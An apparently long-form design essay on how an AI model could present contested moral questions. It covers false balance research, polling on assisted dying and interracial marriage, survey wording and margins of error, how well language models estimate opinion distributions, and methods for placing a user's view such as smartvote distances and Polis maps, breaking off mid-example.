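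The rule as written does not require equal treatment, since it ties the attention a view gets to its acceptance and evidence. The examples are closer to what the critics describe. When asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model assistant gives each side three sentences and does not mention how many people, or how many economists, hold either view. A placement would at least show how many people hold each view. But no reply that withholds a verdict, including a placement, could satisfy a critic who wants the assistant to condemn or defend abortion.

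### When balance misleads

The objection is strongest where the two sides are very unequal. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can correct for false balance in journalism when they are shown the exact numbers.

In three online experiments, nearly 800 Americans saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. They then estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Critics had largely praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. Some participants also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, with an explanation of how the researcher had picked them. Their estimates for the two groups of films differed less than those of people who saw only the counts. The effect was modest, with a Cohen's d of 0.29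 in the first experiment, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third. In the third experiment, participants had to rate each excerpt, so they could not skip it.

Readers' impressions of agreement changed much more. In the third experiment, people who had read the opposing excerpts rated the critics' agreement more than one standard deviation lower than people who had seen only the counts did. Part of that gap may come from the question's wording, because participants judged whether reviews of a film "often disagreed with one another" just after reading ten pairs that did.

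Koehler then switched from films to economics, showing each of 402 people one of four statements and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About 90% of the economists agreed with the statements on a carbon tax and on surge pricing, while the panel was divided over robots and the minimum wage. Adding one comment from each side again made people perceive less agreement among the economists. It also made them less likely to think that economists agreed enough about the carbon tax or surge pricing to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

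Later work on climate change is more encouraging about giving people numbers. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But reminding participants of the broad consensus led them to give less weight to climate change deniers, Northwestern University (2022) reported.

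The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Koehler gave everyone the numbers and found that opposing comments still made the balance of opinion less clear to them. Imundo and Rapp found that stating the consensus helps readers who have already encountered a contrarian. So an assistant that describes two unequal sides should state how unequal they are, but that statement can't be relied on to undo the impression that two matching paragraphs create. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, in which Koehler describes the experiments, calls this kind of reporting "an imperfect remedy".

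These findings apply only partly to moral questions. Participants misjudged how much a group agreed, and people can make that mistake about any group and any subject. Koehler's film critics, for example, were judging whether films were good rather than reporting facts. A summary that gives the arguments for and against slavery equal space would therefore probably make readers overestimate how many people defend it. This is still a prediction, because none of these studies tested a moral question.

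Agreement among climate scientists is a reason to believe what they agree on, because they have examined evidence that most people have not and their claims can be tested. Majority public opinion on assisted dying gives no such reason to believe the majority is right. This is a problem for dividing attention among views by acceptance and evidence. Evidence can correct a popular mistake about the facts, but there may be no such evidence on the moral part of a question, in which case acceptance alone decides how much space each view gets.

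### When the majority is wrong

Gallup's polls on marriage between Black and White people show where that can lead. In 1958, 4% of US adults approved of such marriages, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the state laws against them, 20% approved. Approval first reached a majority in 1997, at 64%. It was 87% in 2013 and 94% in July 2021, the latest reading.

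In 1958, an assistant that gave each view space according to how many people accepted it would have given the case for interracial marriage a sentence or two. An assistant that showed users where their view sat only when opinion was evenly divided would have treated this question as settled, with the wrong answer. Showing users where their view sat on this question would have been accurate but still harmful. A user who wrote that two people in love should be free to marry would have learned that 96% of the country did not share their approval.

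The polls eventually came out right, but this doesn't show that majorities can be trusted in the end, because the 94% is no more proof of who is right than the 4% was. We judge the earlier majority mistaken because its reasons were bad, and we could have said so at the time. Rising support doesn't show which side is right either, because opinion also turns back. Support for legal same-sex marriage in the United States fell from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to about 65% in May 2026, according to 560 The Answer's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026).

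The older polls also show why it matters whose disagreement makes a question contested. In January 1965, Gallup asked about the law instead of personal approval, and Americans were almost evenly divided: 48% favored laws making interracial marriage a crime and 46% opposed them. Among White Southerners, 72% were in favor. In 1968, when Gallup asked people in 13 countries about marriages between White and non-White people, 72% of Americans disapproved, compared with 21% of Swedes. Within the United States that year, 17% of White adults and 56% of non-White adults approved of marriages between Black and White people. The issue was contested or not depending on whether the pollster asked about law or approval, and on who answered. The people the laws were designed to exclude had the least weight in national figures because they were a minority.

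### Testing whether a question is contested

Public opinion is the easiest test to apply, because pollsters have already collected the numbers. It shows whether a placement would be informative, since a user learns little from a chart with nearly everyone in one bar. But as the 1958 poll shows, it can't be used to test whether the moral question is open.

A designer could instead ask whether experts disagree. If philosophers, doctors and lawyers who know the arguments on assisted dying still disagree about it, the dispute probably does not come from a fact the public has missed. Agreement among experts would be weaker evidence that a question is settled, because members of a profession can share a background and its prejudices. The designer also has to decide whether bioethicists, judges or clergy count as experts, and each choice could give a different answer.

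Human-rights norms would have done much better in 1958. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, forbids slavery and gives adults the right to marry "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion". An assistant that relied on it would have contradicted the great majority of Americans on interracial marriage and been right. These norms are also public, and no AI company wrote them, so a user who objects to a verdict can see what it rests on. But they cover few questions clearly. The declaration includes a right to life but does not mention abortion or assisted dying, and people on both sides of those disputes cite it. Governments also negotiated the text, so it records what they could agree on, and a practice it omits may still be gravely wrong.

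The test that best fits the definition of a contested moral question is whether people still disagree after reflection. Researchers can give people good information and time to discuss an issue, then ask for their views again. If most of the disagreement disappears, it probably came from factual mistakes or a lack of thought. If people remain divided and can explain the other side's reasons, the question is contested in the relevant sense. Such studies are expensive and cover few topics. They can also fail when all the participants share a prejudice. For example, a weekend of discussion among White Southerners in 1958 might have changed very little.

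No single test is good enough, but a designer can use several in sequence. Human-rights norms come first, to identify the grave wrongs that call for a verdict. The list of these wrongs should be short and public, and a claim belongs on it only if the norm clearly covers it. Slavery and bans on interracial marriage would be on the list, but abortion would not. For everything else, lasting disagreement among informed people is the best sign that a question is contested. Where nobody has run a deliberation study, disagreement among experts can serve as a substitute. Polls come last, to show whether there is a division worth displaying.

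That leaves questions on which opinion is lopsided but which no norm settles, and whether it is wrong to eat meat may be one. Vegetarians are a small minority in most countries, yet philosophers have defended their view with serious arguments that many meat-eaters have never tried to answer. Telling a user that they belong to a small minority would pressure them without helping them judge those arguments. On such questions, the assistant should start with the reasons on each side and give the percentages if the user asks.

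## Choosing a population and finding its views

To show a user where their view sits, an assistant needs a comparison group and a survey of it. The choice of group usually affects the result most, but the survey's wording can also move it by ten points or more.

### Whose views to use

One example is a user who thinks assisted dying is wrong. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) breaks down the results of the May 2025 Pew survey by religion, party and age. The survey's margins of error are in percentage points and apply to results near 50%.

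| Group | Respondents | Call it morally wrong | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US adults | 8,937 | 35% | ±1.4 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 1,497 | 60% | ±3.2 |
| Black Protestants | 617 | 52% | ±5.3 |
| Catholics | 1,666 | 40% | ±3.2 |
| White Protestants, not evangelical | 1,130 | 25% | ±3.7 |
| Atheists | 584 | 5% | ±5.4 |
| Ages 18–29 | 865 | 33% | ±4.1 |
| Ages 65 and over | 2,745 | 39% | ±2.5 |

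Most White evangelicals share the user's view, but only a minority of Catholics and very few atheists do. Where someone with the opposite view sits also depends on the group, since 34% of all adults but 66% of atheists call the practice morally acceptable. Views on the practice hardly differ by age, but views on pornography differ a great deal, with 45% of adults under 30 calling it wrong to view, compared with 67% of those aged 65 and over. A designer therefore can't use the same list of traits for every question.

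For most users, the adults of their own country are a sensible default, since they live under the same laws and take part in the same debate. In the United States, however, each state decides whether assisted dying is legal. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia now permit it, including the recent additions of Illinois and New York, according to Leppert. A voter in another state might prefer to know what people there think, but a national poll of 1,000 adults averages only 20 people per state.

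Users who mention their religion may want to know how fellow believers answer. That is different from what their religion teaches. Catholic doctrine prohibits assisted dying, yet 59% of US Catholics told Pew that it is morally acceptable or not a moral issue. If a user asks "What do Catholics think?", the assistant should give both the doctrine and the survey result and make clear which is which.

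A figure for the whole world depends on how researchers combine countries, so it is a less neutral comparison than it sounds. Most international surveys interview between 1,000 and 2,000 people in each country, so if researchers simply pool the answers, Iceland counts for about as much as India. Weighting by population instead makes India count for more than all of Western Europe.

People who have faced the decision know things that the general public does not, but they are hard to survey. Patients who had an assisted death can't answer questions about it, which leaves relatives, patients who are still deciding and patients who changed their minds. General polls also miss many of the people most directly affected. Pew's target population, for example, excludes people living in institutions such as nursing homes.

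An assistant could also compare a user's view with those of doctors and nurses who care for dying patients, but it should not treat a professional body's position as a survey of its members. According to Leppert, the American Medical Association opposes assisted dying and the American Psychological Association is officially neutral, but neither position shows how many doctors or psychologists agree with it. Specialists also know more than the public about prognosis and pain relief, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether a patient may choose to die.

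The assistant should apply its default population before it looks at the results, because choosing a population afterwards makes it easy to steer the user. It can then let the user switch to another group. If the user has mentioned belonging to a group in which their view is clearly more or less common, the assistant should offer the figures for both that group and the default population.

### How the question changes the result

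Pollsters have asked Americans about assisted dying in many ways. Gallup's *Americans' Views on Euthanasia and Doctor-Assisted Suicide* gives two questions about the law, and Gallup asks each half of its sample one of them. Lifeway (2025), an evangelical research firm, asked about morality and let people say they weren't sure. Rasmussen Reports' *Support for Doctor-Assisted Suicide Declines* compares two polls about state laws, and the firm's *Questions* (2025) has the wording.

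| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | May 2024, half of about 1,000 US adults | Should the law allow doctors "to end the patient's life by some painless means"? | 71% yes |
| Gallup | May 2024, the other half | Should the law allow doctors "to assist the patient to commit suicide"? | 66% yes |
| Gallup | May 2024, about 1,000 US adults | Is doctor-assisted suicide "morally acceptable or morally wrong"? | 53% acceptable, 40% wrong |
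| Evans and Corichi | May 2025, 8,937 US adults | Morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue: "patients choosing to end their lives with the help of a doctor"? | 34% acceptable, 29% not a moral issue, 35% wrong |
| Lifeway | 2025, 1,200 US adults | Is physician-assisted suicide morally acceptable? (paraphrase) | 51% yes, 32% no, 17% not sure |
| Rasmussen Reports | January 2025, 1,311 US adults | Support or oppose "a law allowing voluntary euthanasia in the state where you live"? | 54% support |
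| Rasmussen Reports | April 2026, US adults | Support or oppose legal voluntary euthanasia in their state? (paraphrase) | 47% support, 32% oppose, 21% undecided |

Gallup's two questions about the law differ in more than the word "suicide". The first concerns a patient with an incurable disease and requires a request from "the patient and his or her family". The second adds that the patient is "living in severe pain" and requires only the patient's own request. The acts also differ. According to Catholic World Report's *American support for euthanasia based on ‘false dichotomy,’ Catholic researcher says*, euthanasia means that someone else, such as a doctor, directly ends the patient's life, while in assisted suicide the patient does it with help.

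With about 500 people in each half, a gap of five points could be due to chance. But Gallup reports that support under the "suicide" wording was once as low as 51%, while support under the "painless means" wording has varied only modestly over three decades, so the gap must have been much wider in some years.

Asking about morality instead of the law makes a larger difference. In the same month, 66% of Gallup's respondents said the law should let doctors assist a suicide, but only 53% called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable. Some people evidently think the law should allow it even though they don't consider it morally acceptable. An assistant that answers a moral question with a figure about the law would overstate how many people find the practice morally acceptable.

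The answer options also affect the result. In 2016, Lifeway gave people no way to say they were unsure, and 67% called the practice morally acceptable while 33% disagreed. In 2025, when people could say they were unsure, 51% called it acceptable and 32% disagreed. Among those who gave an opinion that year, the share who found it acceptable was 51 / (51 + 32), or 61%. If the unsure would have split the same way, the new option accounts for about ten points of the 16-point drop.

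A yes-or-no result also leaves out the conditions people attach to their support. In April 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters who should be eligible. Of these, 32% chose people with severe physical illnesses and less than six months to live, 25% chose people with severe physical and mental illnesses and no meaningful prospect of recovery, and 17% chose anyone able to clearly state a wish to die. A yes-or-no poll would count all these voters as supporters, although they disagree about most of the hard cases.

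### Where to find surveys

Gallup has the longest record for the United States. It first asked the "painless means" question in 1947, when 37% said yes. Its samples of about 1,000 are too small to show the views of most religious groups separately. Pew's samples are often several times larger, but Pew repeats a given moral question less regularly. The General Social Survey, which the research organization NORC has run since 1972, has asked a nearly identical question since 1977. The survey usually runs every two years, so its latest figures can be old.

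The World Values Survey covers the most countries, with more than 60 in its seventh wave (2017 to 2022). Respondents rate euthanasia from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The item doesn't describe the patient or the act, so people in different countries may have different practices in mind. A score of 6 also doesn't translate into "acceptable" or "wrong".

The International Social Survey Programme has stricter rules, requiring random national samples of at least 1,000 people per country, but it covers a different topic each year and may not return to one for a decade. Its 2022 survey on family and gender roles included 32 countries, only one of them in Africa and none in Latin America. Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally* (2026) is more recent and asks about several contested behaviors, but it covers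 fewer countries than either.

### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error describes how far a percentage may be off because the pollster happened to reach these people and not others. For a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the reported share and n is the number of respondents. For the 35% who told Pew that assisted dying is wrong, this gives 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 8,937), or about 1.0 percentage point.

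That is too optimistic, because Pew's sample is not a simple random one. Pew weights the answers so that groups who rarely respond count in proportion to their share of the population, and weighting makes the estimate less precise. Pew reports a margin of 1.4 points for a result of 50%. A simple random sample would need 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.014)² = 4,900 people to have that margin, so Pew's 8,937 respondents provide about as much information as 4,900 people drawn at random. With 4,900 in the formula, the margin for the 35% is 1.3 points, which gives a range from 33.7% to 36.3%. If Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the figure it would get by surveying everyone the same way.

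An assistant should calculate the margin of error from the number of people who answered the particular question. Pew asked only half of the respondents some of the questions in this survey, and for those questions the margin of error on a result of 35% would be 1.9 points.

Margins of error also limit what the assistant can tell users about a subgroup. The 60% among White evangelicals is clearly a majority. The 52% among Black Protestants has a margin of 5.3 points, so the true share could easily be below half, and the assistant should call the group "about evenly divided". Estimates for narrower groups are less reliable, and a figure for young Black Protestants in the South would be nearly useless. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) point out that even large surveys run short of respondents when researchers divide them by several characteristics at once.

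None of these calculations cover people who never took part. Of the households Pew invited to its panel, 11% answered the recruitment survey. Of those who answered, 73% agreed to join, 35% of the joiners were still active, and 94% of the active members Pew invited completed this survey. Multiplying these rates gives 2.6%, which Pew rounds to 3%. Weighting corrects for differences in age, education, religion and party, among other traits. But if people who distrust institutions refuse surveys and also distrust doctors, weighting may not correct for their absence.

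The margin of error also leaves out the effects of wording, answers that people give to look good, and changes of opinion since the survey. Online polls that anyone can join also attract people who answer carelessly or pretend to be someone else. These respondents tend to pick positive answers, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), so they can inflate support for almost anything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways to screen them out. One way, matching respondents to voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine people.

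### Looking up a number or estimating it

An assistant can search for a named survey and copy its figures, or it can estimate the figures from what the model learned in training. Estimating is faster and works for any question and any population, including ones nobody has surveyed. Researchers have compared models with opinion polls since 2023, when OpinionQA introduced a test built from Pew questions.

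*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared ten models' repeated judgments with those of commenters on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The best single models' share of "acceptable" judgments differed from the commenters' share by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters were about evenly split, the GPT models were off by about 34 points because they often kept giving the same answer.

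This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model that always gives the majority's answer will be off by five points when 95% of people agree and by 50 points when they are evenly split. The commenters also don't represent any country. But people split on contested questions, which are the ones that call for a placement, so a designer can't rely on a model's repeated answers for them.

The models in that study gave their own judgments, whereas *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe how people would answer. The paper used 144 scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and 38 beliefs about family life that the International Social Survey Programme had surveyed in 32 countries. In one method, the model estimated the proportion of people who would choose each answer. In another, it estimated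 the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and the researchers used these to build a bell-shaped distribution.

They measured the error as the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ is the share of people who gave answer k and qₖ is the model's figure. It equals the share of responses that would have to move to another answer for the two distributions to match. On the scenarios, GPT-5's error was 0.54 with repeated answers, 0.30 with an average and standard deviation, and 0.27 with proportions. On the family beliefs, pooled over all countries, GPT-4.1's error fell from 0.52 with repeated answers to 0.13 with proportions. So models know considerably more about moral disagreement than their own repeated answers reveal.

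An error of 0.13 is still large for placing a user's view. If a model estimated that 48% of Americans call assisted dying wrong, 21% call it acceptable and 29% say it isn't a moral issue, its error against Pew's results would be 0.13. A user who thinks assisted dying is wrong would read that almost half the country agrees with them, when about a third does. Accuracy also varied by country. The correlation between GPT-4.1's estimates of average answers and the real averages was 0.69 in the United States but only 0.34 in Japan and 0.32 in Greece.

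Another weakness is that models' ratings can change too little when a small rewording alters a scenario's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios to give it a different meaning. On a scale from −4 to 4, people rated a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" at 2.6 and one to release "rightfully convicted prisoners" at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. Over all 30 scenarios, the rewording shifted people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The other three models tested shifted by between 0.75 and 1.25 points.

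Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". Participants did find them more confusing, and once the researchers accounted for confusion and for how much people's ratings varied, the models' extra error was no longer statistically significant. On 72 clearer rewordings, the correlation between models' and people's average ratings was between 0.89 and 0.95. This is a good answer to the general charge that models can't follow a change in meaning, but it doesn't explain the result for the prisoners scenario, which is clear. Neither team tested the kind of change that matters most here, such as the one between Gallup's two questions about the law.

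A model's confidence is a poor guide to which estimates to trust. In Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated to how close those ratings were to people's averages, but it was higher where the estimated proportions fit better. On the pooled family beliefs, GPT-4.1 made larger errors when it was more confident. The models were better at estimating how much people disagreed. GPT-5's estimates of the spread of people's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the real spread.

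Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. An assistant that relied on them might tell an evangelical user that nearly all evangelicals hold a view when four in ten do not. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that simulated polls can reproduce overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but fail on almost everything else. Verasight has an interest in that result because it sells polls of real people, but the result is consistent with Pew's.

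Newer models may well estimate better, but a designer can check an estimate only against a survey, and where a survey exists the assistant can use it instead. Schröder and colleagues cite a version of this argument against replacing participants with models in psychology experiments. The argument is stronger for placement, because the user has no way to notice a wrong percentage.

An assistant can also make mistakes when it looks up a survey. Rasmussen's headline is about "doctor-assisted suicide", but its survey question is about "voluntary euthanasia". Tables can also lose their layout when software converts a web page to text. In one plain-text copy of Leppert's article, the rows about the importance of religion have shifted by a column, so it appears that 31% of people who consider religion somewhat important call assisted dying acceptable. In the original table, Pew Research Center's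 *Majorities across several religious groups say physician-assisted death is morally permissible*, 31% of this group call it wrong and 36% call it acceptable. An assistant can catch many such mistakes by checking that each row adds up to about 100% and by reading the question in the pollster's own document.

### What to tell the user

A placement should state the population, the date, the wording, the source and the uncertainty. The earlier sample placement on assisted dying gives the population, date and source but paraphrases the question. It should quote Pew's wording and add: "The sampling error is about 1.3 points either way. Polls with different wording get different results, and opinion may have changed since." The assistant should link to the survey and can give details such as the response rate only when users ask.

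If a newer poll differs, as Gallup's near-even split in May 2026 does, the assistant should mention it separately. The pollsters asked different questions, so an average of the two results would not measure the response to either question.

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to help a patient with advanced dementia die based on a request they made years earlier, and the assistant finds no relevant survey from the user's country. It could write, "I couldn't find a survey on this from your country. There are polls about terminally ill patients who can still decide for themselves, but that is a different case, so I can't tell you how common your view is." It may add that people probably disagree, since models are fairly good at recognizing disagreement, but it should not give a percentage. It can then explain the main positions and the arguments for them.

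## Asking for the user's view and placing it

Once the assistant has survey results, it needs an answer from the user that it can compare with them. It can then place the user by finding their answer among the responses to one question, measuring how far a set of their answers is from other people's, or drawing a map. Each method discards part of the user's view, and technical choices that few users notice can change where the user is placed.

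### Getting an answer that fits the survey

The safest approach is to ask the user the survey's question word for word, with the same answer options, before showing any figures. If the assistant leaves out an option, such as "not a moral issue" in Pew's question on assisted dying, a user who would have chosen it has to pick another answer and is placed in the wrong group. Asking first may also reduce the figures' influence on the user's answer.

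The assistant can place an unsure user only if the survey counted people who were unsure. Lifeway's 2025 poll did, so the assistant can tell the user how large that group was. Pew gave respondents no option to say they were unsure, so the assistant should show an unsure user Pew's results without marking a position. It should not put them in the middle of a scale, because being undecided is different from holding a moderate view.

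Other users have a definite view that depends on the case, such as "It's fine for someone with weeks to live, but not for someone with depression." The assistant should ask about the two cases separately and look for a survey that does the same. If it finds none, it should tell the user that the available question doesn't fit their view.

It is risky for the assistant to infer the user's view from something they have already said about the topic instead of asking. Polis, a tool that groups people by their votes on short statements, makes this kind of inference when it records participants as agreeing with any statement they submit. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) used participants' other votes to predict what they thought of their own statements. It predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the 6,980 statements where a prediction was possible. Nobody asked the participants, so the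 true share could be quite different, but people do submit views they reject, for instance to see how others respond.

What users write to an assistant doesn't always reflect their own moral view. They may be quoting a relative, trying out an argument or drafting an essay for a class. The assistant should therefore say what it has inferred and let the user correct it: "From what you've written, I think you'd choose 'morally wrong'. The other options were 'morally acceptable' and 'not a moral issue'. Which is closest to your view?"

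Asking also creates a privacy risk, because the answer becomes part of a record. A view on abortion or assisted dying can hint at someone's religion or party, and the record may be linked to their name. European Union data protection law gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious and philosophical beliefs. Removing names helps but may not prevent identification. Once the organizer of a Polis conversation creates a report, anyone who finds the report's address can download the anonymized votes. Gelauff collected 271 such datasets, with 8.6 million votes, by searching the web. Someone who knows a participant well might recognize them from a row of 30 votes, although Gelauff did not test this.

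The assistant needs very little of this data to place a user's view. The survey results are already public, so it can make the comparison within the conversation without saving the user's answer to its long-term memory. It can also show the whole table and let users find their own row without giving an answer.

### One question with ordered answers

Suppose a survey asks how often it is morally acceptable for a doctor to help a terminally ill patient die, and gets these invented results:

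| Answer | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 12% |
| Rarely | 15% |
| About half the time | 10% |
| Usually | 33% |
| Always | 30% |

A user who answers "rarely" shares that answer with 15% of respondents. Another 12% chose a lower answer on the scale, and 73% (10 + 33 + 30) chose a higher one.

A percentile squeezes these three figures into one. The usual convention for tied answers counts half of the people who gave the same answer as below the user:

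percentile = share below + ½ × share with the same answer = 12 + 7.5 = 19.5

Telling someone "you are at the 19th percentile" on a moral view is misleading, even though the arithmetic is correct. People know percentiles from exam results, where a low number means poor performance. This number is low only because the pollster put "never" at the bottom. With the order reversed, the same user would be at 73 + 7.5 = 80.5.

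The percentile also depends on how finely the pollster divides the scale. If the survey had combined "never" and "rarely" into a single answer, 27% would have chosen it and the user would be at the 13.5th percentile, although nobody's view had changed. A percentile makes no sense for a question like Pew's, because "not a moral issue" is neither above nor below "morally wrong".

It is better to give the shares in words: "15% gave the same answer as you. 12% think it is acceptable less often than you do, and 73% think it is acceptable more often." The assistant can add that 37% gave the user's answer or one next to it, so that the user doesn't assume the 73% all hold a very different view.

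### Distance over several questions

One question rarely captures a whole view on assisted dying. Voting advice applications deal with this by comparing answers to dozens of questions. The Swiss tool smartvote codes "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, then adds up the differences between a voter's answers and a candidate's, a measure called the city-block distance. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) gives the example of a voter who says yes to four questions and a candidate who answers no, rather no, rather yes and yes. The differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 of a possible 400, so the two match by 50%.

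Voters can also mark a question as important, which gives it a weight of 2, or as unimportant, which gives it 0.5. With weights, the match is

match = 100 × (1 − Σ wᵢ|uᵢ − pᵢ| / (100 × Σ wᵢ))

where uᵢ is the user's answer to question i, pᵢ is the other position's answer and wᵢ is the weight. The tool leaves out any question the voter skips.

An assistant could use the same method to compare a user with, say, the typical answers of two groups in a survey. In this invented example, the user is close to both:

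| Question | User | Position A | Position B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill adults die? | Yes (100) | Yes (100) | Rather yes (75) |
| Should they be allowed to help people with an incurable illness who are not dying? | Rather no (25) | No (0) | Rather yes (75) |
| Should doctors who object have to refer patients to a colleague? | No (0) | Yes (100) | No (0) |
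| Should a request count if the patient wrote it before developing dementia? | Rather yes (75) | Rather yes (75) | No (0) |

With equal weights, the differences from position A add up to 0 + 25 + 100 + 0 = 125, a match of about 69%. The differences from position B add up to 25 + 50 + 0 + 75 = 150, a match of 62.5%, so position A is closer.

Now suppose the user is a doctor who cares most about the question on referrals and marks it as important. The largest possible distance rises to 500. The distance from A becomes 225, a match of 55%, and the distance from B stays at 150, a match of 70%. Position B is now closer, although the user has not changed any answers. This is reasonable because the doctor disagrees with A on the question that matters most to them. But a user who never changes the weights is also weighting the questions, by treating them all as equally important.

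The formula for distance can change the result too. Another description of smartvote's method uses Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Even with equal weights, the user is then √(25² + 100²) = 103 from position A and √(25² + 50² + 75²) = 94 from position B. B is the closer match because squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several moderate ones. *The design effects of voting advice applications* recalculated matches from the answers of real users of StemWijzer, a popular Dutch tool, and found that the advice depended strongly on the spatial model used.

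Designers also disagree about weights. The Austrian site wahlkabine.at (2024) lets users rate each question's importance from 1 to 9 and also takes into account how important it is to each party. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), only lets users double a statement's weight. In the worked example in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a user answers 36 statements and doubles seven. Removing the doubling changes none of the four parties' scores by more than four percentage points, and the same party comes first either way. Weights mainly matter when the leading positions are close together, as they are in the invented example.

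When they are that close, an assistant should say that the user is about equally near to both positions and name the questions on which the user disagrees with each. That is more useful than naming one as the closest, and it doesn't depend on the formula.

### Do these tools change how people vote?

Voting advice applications are the most widely used tools that show people how their views compare with others'. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Their effects are only a rough guide to how users would respond to seeing where their moral view sits, because the applications compare users with parties they can vote for, and the results look like a recommendation.

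Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome for users and non-users. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | All studies (95% interval) | Randomised experiments only (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting in the election | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
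| Changing one's vote choice | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

If 70% of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that about 81% of users do, while 1.24 means about 74%. Most of the studies are observational, and people who look for a voting tool tend to be more interested in politics already. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to invite. Their intervals for both outcomes include 1, so they don't show that the tools affect either.

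Later studies found the same for turnout. Swiss cantons got smartvote at different times, so *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) could compare cantons with and without it. Turnout did not change, but more voters split their ballots between parties, and no particular party seemed to benefit. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European Parliament election. Inviting people to use a voting tool had no significant effect on whether they voted, how often they switched parties or what they knew about politics. Only about 40% of those invited used the tool, but an analysis that adjusted for this found no effect either.

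The advice can still influence users. As Germann and colleagues point out, it can push some to switch parties and reassure others that they should stay, so the average rate of switching may not change. In their experiment, they surveyed more than 3,000 British voters around the 2024 general election and recorded which advice each person received, or would have received. Users came to prefer the parties that the tool had matched them with. The effect shrank over time but lasted past the election, and it changed how undecided voters voted. When the researchers looked only at vote switching, as most earlier experiments had, they found no effect.

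Frese and colleagues also compared parties that only just came first in a user's results with parties that only just missed. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the tool helps people vote for the party closest to their views. But parties this close to the cutoff match the user almost equally well, so much of the extra support must come from the ranking itself. The risk for designers is that a choice between two distance formulas can decide which position comes first, which can influence people.

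### Polis and its map

Voting advice applications start from a fixed questionnaire. In Polis, participants write many of the statements themselves, and the software uses the votes to identify which disagreements matter most. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains the method.

The software records an agree vote as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Here is an invented conversation with five participants:

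| Participant | Terminally ill adults should have a right to help in dying | Legal assisted dying would put pressure on disabled people | Hospices need more money | Doctors who object should have to refer patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Eli | 0 | not seen | 1 | 0 |

The software first replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Eli never saw the statement about disabled people, and the other four votes on it average 0, so Eli gets a 0.

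Next, it reduces the four columns to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the participants differ most. It first subtracts each column's average, which turns everyone's vote on hospices into 0. Participants then differ most on the first two statements, since everyone who agrees with one disagrees with the other. So a participant's horizontal position is the first vote minus the second, divided by √2, and the vertical position is the vote on referrals. Ana is at (1.4, 1), Ben at (1.4, −1), Carla at (−1.4, 1), Dev at (−1.4, −1) and Eli at (0, 0).

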